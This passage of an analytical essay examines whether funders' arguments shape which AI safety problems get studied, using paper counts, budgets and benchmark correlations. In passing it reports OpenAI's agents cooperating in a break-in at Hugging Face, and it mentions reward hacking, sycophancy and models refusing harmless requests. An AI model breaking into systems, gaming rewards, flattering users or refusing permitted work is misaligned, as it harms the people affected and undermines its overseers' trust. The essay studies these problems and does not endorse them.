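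This argument is a sensible one to put to legislators who want economic growth, and he may well be right about hospitals and banks, where mistakes can have serious consequences. It is weaker as a general account of what holds AI back. ChatGPT spread very quickly without any independent certification, which suggests that many people will use a system they can't fully rely on if it is convenient and its mistakes do them little harm. Even the Action Plan listed distrust as only one of several obstacles.

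Aguirre's argument also covers only the harms that users worry about. If a popular system put other people out of work or helped a criminal attack a water company, the case for testing it would have to rest on the harm to those people.

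## What counts of papers and budgets show about studied and neglected problems

Anthony Aguirre and the Trump administration both argued that safety helps adoption, but they wanted different research. If a funder's argument determines which problems get studied, government spending and published research should reflect it. The two framings lead to roughly these predictions.

| Kind of research | If funders want adoption | If funders want a brake |
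|---|---|---|
| Faults that buyers and users notice | Much | Some |
| Users' trust, and explanations for them | Much | Little |
| Dangerous abilities, tested before release | Some, where a buyer or regulator insists | Much |
| Hazards with no known fix | Little | Much |
| Effects on people once a system is in use | Little, unless they put users off | Much, but only if someone can still restrict or withdraw the system |

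Post-deployment research studies the effects of systems in use. By that stage, the adoption that some funders wanted has happened, and it is too late for others to prevent the release.

### The word "trust" in the Pentagon's budget

The Pentagon's advisers had treated distrust as an obstacle to autonomy since 2012, but few descriptions of autonomy and AI research in its 2020 budget documents mentioned trust. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, examined the documents that the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and DARPA sent to Congress to justify their research plans for the 2020 fiscal year. These documents described 2,312 components, the smallest units of research in the budget. A keyword search linked 789 of them to autonomy and 287 to AI. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 (2.3%) and 11 of the 287 (3.8%).

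These numbers are limited evidence that most of the Pentagon's laboratory work did not match the reason its leaders gave for research. The keywords for autonomy included "algorithm", "predictive" and "automatic", so many of the 789 components may have involved no operator whose trust mattered. A project on testing or explanation could also build trust without its short public description using the word. The count also gives a small component the same weight as a large one.

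Konaev and colleagues did not count research on safety and security, because any list of keywords would have missed many relevant programmes or included unrelated ones. They instead read the programme descriptions and judged that most mentioned no safety or security features. Specialists they consulted, including some inside the department, largely agreed. DARPA was the main exception, with Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy among its programmes. The same objection to keyword lists applies to their count of "trust".

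They also made the enabler argument, warning that gaps in research on trust could keep the armed forces from using AI effectively. But they wanted researchers to study excessive trust as well, citing the Patriot missile batteries that killed friendly forces in 2003, partly because of uncritical trust in automation.

The whole Defense Department asked for $800 million for AI in fiscal year 2021, but by July 2025 the Army alone wanted $486 million for basic AI research and development, according to Defense One (2025). A count from 2020 can't show how much of the newer money goes to safety.

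### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, the team identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics.

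| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Total | 2,540 | 6,899 |
| Safety's share | 15% | 11.5% |

Strauss and colleagues label the second row "All Generative AI", but the numbers add up to 9,439 only if that row excludes the safety papers. When they divide credit for joint papers among institutions, the shares are 16% and 12%.

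Companies gave safety a larger share of their published work than universities did. But they increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of it before release, and their research on bias declined.

The team also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They found such words in 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%), again dividing the credit for joint work. The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, not only of safety papers. The two groups also differ in the share of their output that covers each topic, which these totals don't show.

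| Topic | Company papers | Share of output | University papers | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, and gave misinformation about a third of the universities' share. This fits the enabler framing, since customers complain when a chatbot invents a court case, but the victims of a disinformation campaign are usually not the customers. Excluding accuracy, the totals are about 3% for companies and 5% for universities.

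The keyword search was crude, so the 4% and 6% could be too high or too low. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about diagnosing patients. It also picked up papers that had nothing to do with safety, and only 18% of the finance papers were safety papers. The search terms for persuasion and addiction included "reward hacking", which means that a model learns to score well without doing its task. Researchers often study that problem before release.

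The count of company work is also incomplete. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, and could not count research that companies kept private. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies that run chatbots do both every day.

In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They found that the companies' research was concentrated on a few topics.

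| Topic | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0% |

The companies' published research matched neither prediction closely. Its emphasis on human feedback fits the enabler framing, because RLHF made language models much easier to sell. Interpretability fits that framing less well, since it did little at the time to make chatbots more useful, and tests for dangerous abilities fit the brake framing better.

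Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, make it easier to comply with regulation, or make its product more useful. They expected these incentives to remain weak for research on interacting AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI may have studied such behaviour privately, so the count of zero papers doesn't prove that nobody had looked into it, but other laboratories could not have learned from unpublished work.

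### Harms that build up slowly

Strauss and colleagues found no papers on people becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them. A year later, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for such work in the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading technical conferences of 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. More than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only 10 with effects on thinking or mental health. Two of these concerned addiction, and none concerned deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising because a machine does the work.

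A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result. The choice of conferences matters more, because doctors and psychologists publish elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a medical study in which doctors performed colonoscopies less well after getting used to AI assistance. They also cite a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though this correlation can't show which came first.

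So computer scientists neglected these harms, but researchers in other fields studied them. This matters because a psychologist can measure dependence on a chatbot but usually can't retrain it. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest training assistants to ask users questions that make them think, and sometimes to encourage them to stop using the assistant. A company that wants more people to use its product has little reason to fund research on getting them to use it less.

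A small number of papers is a sign of neglect only if the subject deserves more. One 2025 survey, based mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. A report written with OpenAI found that practical guidance, writing and looking up information made up nearly 78% of ChatGPT use. Reddit users who write about AI are probably not typical, but even a small share of ChatGPT's 700 million users in mid-2025 is a lot of people, and ten papers seem few by comparison.

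The two counts appear to conflict on bias. Strauss and colleagues found that companies were publishing less research on it, but Chalkidis and Søgaard found discrimination and hate speech among the main concerns in the companies' own technical documents from 2022 to 2025. Both findings can be right, because a company can test each model for bias and report the score without publishing any research. Bias would then look neglected in a count of papers but not in a count of mentions, which would include even a poor test.

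### Attacks and defences

A funder who wants AI to be adopted should prefer research that fixes systems, while one who wants to slow deployment should also value research that proves a system is unsafe. In AI security, researchers publish more on attacking AI systems than on defending them. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

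In another 21 surveys, the average ratio of attacks to defences was 2.15 to 1. That average exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites four attacks for every defence and another of the same size cites four defences for every attack, the total is balanced, but the average of the two ratios is 2.125. Together, the 21 surveys cite about 1.6 attacks per defence, although some papers probably appear in more than one survey.

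This surplus of attacks varies with the place of publication, which weakens the support it seems to give the brake framing. Among the papers the 16 reviews cited, those from security conferences and journals included 2.1 attacks per defence, while those from AI conferences and journals included 1.12. NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more defences than attacks. The surplus may therefore reflect what peer reviewers reward more than what funders want. An attack needs to work only once to be worth publishing, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang adds that good defences often require costly engineering, and that companies may use defences they don't publish.

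The 16 reviews were not a random sample of the field. One review of a single type of attack cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews of defensive methods cited more defence papers than attack papers.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Counting papers labelled "safety" assumes that the label is accurate. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, questioned this by examining the benchmarks that researchers use to show progress. Their title is a name for presenting a general improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. They checked each benchmark as follows:

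1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and reasoning.
2. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread.
3. They calculated the weighted combination of the tests that best separated the models, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation between models, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
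4. They ranked the models by capability score and by score on a safety benchmark, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

The measure in the last step is Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose the safety ranking of five models matches their ability ranking, except that the top two are swapped and the bottom two are swapped. Four models then have ranks that differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

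| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
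| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were as closely tied to ability as a typical ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were entangled with ability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse. They were more sycophantic and knew more about dangerous biology.

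A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers, which benefits patients whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues argued that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve, which is sensible if the trend continues. But a comparison between models can't show whether a particular training method makes one model safer, and it doesn't justify their sweeping conclusion that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research.

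They suggested three reasons ordinary research gets labeled as safety research: a safety team or well-known safety researcher produced it, a company wants good publicity, or an applicant wants a grant. The third reason makes it harder to trace research back to a funder's argument. If applicants describe the same project to one funder as an aid to adoption and to another as a safeguard against catastrophe, each funder's argument affects only how the application is written.

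Later work has partly supported these findings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, though sometimes negatively, with ability benchmarks than with one another. The main exceptions were tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The results held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

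One of their examples is BBQ, a test of bias with questions about ambiguous situations. A model might read that a man and a woman often go to the gym, and be asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. They also warn that two good tests of bias may disagree because bias has several forms.

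For AI agents, how closely safety scores track general ability depends on how researchers calculate them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test that asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that the model correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU scores. A program that called every record unsafe would have an F1 of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models tested.

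The same study also shows that small samples can mislead. When Wang and colleagues compared seven models, they found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between judging safe records to be safe on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark. The correlation disappeared (0.02) when they compared 18 models. The 2024 study's 26 models are a firmer basis than seven, but its exact correlations could also change with a different set of models.

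These findings weaken the comparison between companies and universities. If much of what researchers call safety work mainly improves general ability, the companies' 15% may reflect how they label research as much as what they study.

### Does the argument cause the neglect?

Two teams using different samples found that researchers neglect effects on people after release, which is fairly good evidence of the neglect. There is much weaker evidence that the funder's argument caused it. Both teams sorted papers by topic without recording why funders paid for them, and several other causes would produce a similar pattern.

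One reason some problems get more study is that they are easier to measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only known risks with prepared prompts. Only two looked for completely unforeseen behaviour. For 166 (79%), the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude reply and a recipe for poison as equal failures if the benchmark covers both. Tests of agents have similar limits. Of the 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 34 ran in closed test environments and 28 scored the results by fixed rules.

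The difficulty of testing is a good explanation for the lack of work on deskilling. A researcher can check in an afternoon whether a model refuses 1,000 harmful prompts, but needs months and human volunteers to find out whether people write worse after relying on it. This difficulty doesn't explain why companies published less on bias, for which plenty of quick tests exist.

Access to data is another possible cause. Companies hold records of what users ask and how models respond, while outsiders depend on incidents that reach the press and a few released sets of conversations. These records matter because a test score alone can't show how much harm occurs. Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones in a test. They also report that 0.14% of requests in a public collection of real conversations were hateful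 and 5.93% were sexual. Multiplying each frequency by the share of requests the model didn't refuse gives about 7 hateful answers and 900 sexual ones per 100,000 requests. The model would therefore give about 130 times as many sexual answers as hateful ones, although its refusal rates in the test differed by only about ten percentage points.

Companies publish less than universities do on the effects of AI systems in use, even though companies have the data, so lack of data is not the only obstacle. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since a study that finds harm could help someone sue them. The joint study by MIT and OpenAI shows that outsiders can study emotional dependence when a company cooperates.

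Regulation may also influence which problems companies work on. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies concentrate on areas where they could break the law, such as discrimination and illegal content. This argument fits the companies' technical documents better than their research papers, because a company may need a test result to satisfy a regulator but doesn't need to do new research on bias.

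Researchers also tend to take up the problems their own community discusses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mainly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. A language model scored nearly all the papers and classified 95.4% of those as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. Most had no particular need to, since a paper on a faulty reward model can be good without discussing discrimination. But separate communities can focus on different problems even when their funders make the same argument.

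### Why universities show nearly the same gap

Commercial motives don't seem to explain the neglect, because universities don't sell chatbots and their researchers left much of the gap unfilled too. They did more work than companies on medicine and misinformation, but still only 6% of their output was on high-stakes areas. Almost none of the 18,000 conference papers, from universities and companies alike, dealt with dependence or lost skills.

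University researchers may be following the companies. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22, so companies have considerable influence over which questions seem important. Academics also depend on the companies' models, and a new model gives them something to test straight away. Chalkidis and Søgaard call this research capture, though they say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception. The evidence doesn't establish who followed whom, and academics and companies could both have turned to alignment because language models had suddenly become capable enough to need it.

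The same gap could also have different causes among companies and academics. Companies have the data but little reason to publish what they find. Academics have little data and need publishable results within a few years, which favours a benchmark over a long study of users.

Both framings may also direct researchers towards the period before release. A seller who wants to show that a model is good enough to launch and a critic who wants it held back can use the same test for dangerous abilities. Neither gains much from learning five years later that students who relied on the model write badly. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of research on effects after release on commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. If they are right, people with opposite views about release have both contributed to this neglect.

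Research on self-driving cars gives some support to the idea that the power to act on a result after release matters at least as much as the argument a funder makes beforehand. Much of this research, including Waymo's crash comparison and the school bus investigations, took place after release, when officials still had decisions to make. But a crash is also much easier to recognise than a lost skill, so this doesn't prove that regulators' powers made the difference.

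### What a better test would compare

A good test would examine a funder that changed its argument while its budget and field stayed much the same. Britain's AI Security Institute is a candidate, since its stated emphasis changed in 2025 but much of its testing did not. Researchers could compare its projects before and after the change with those of a similar body that kept its original argument. If both moved towards security at the same time, the cause was probably something they shared, such as more capable models.

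The test should include rejected applications. If a funder turns down good proposals on hazards with no known fix, its priorities are shaping the research. If nobody submits such proposals, the cause lies elsewhere. Conferences may not publish such work, or researchers may guess that the funder doesn't want it and not apply. Interviews could help tell these explanations apart.

People who classify the projects should not know who funded them or why. They should record whether each project covers the period before or after release, whether its design allowed for a bad result, and who could act on one. They should count money and staff time as well as papers, because a four-year study of 1,000 users and a benchmark that took a month may each produce one paper.

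The sample would need to be large. If 6% of projects under one argument studied effects after release, and 12% under the other, researchers would need about 350 projects from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. York's whole programme had 26 demonstrators, so a single funder of that size could not supply enough projects. Several governments and charities would have to open their records, including the applications they refused.
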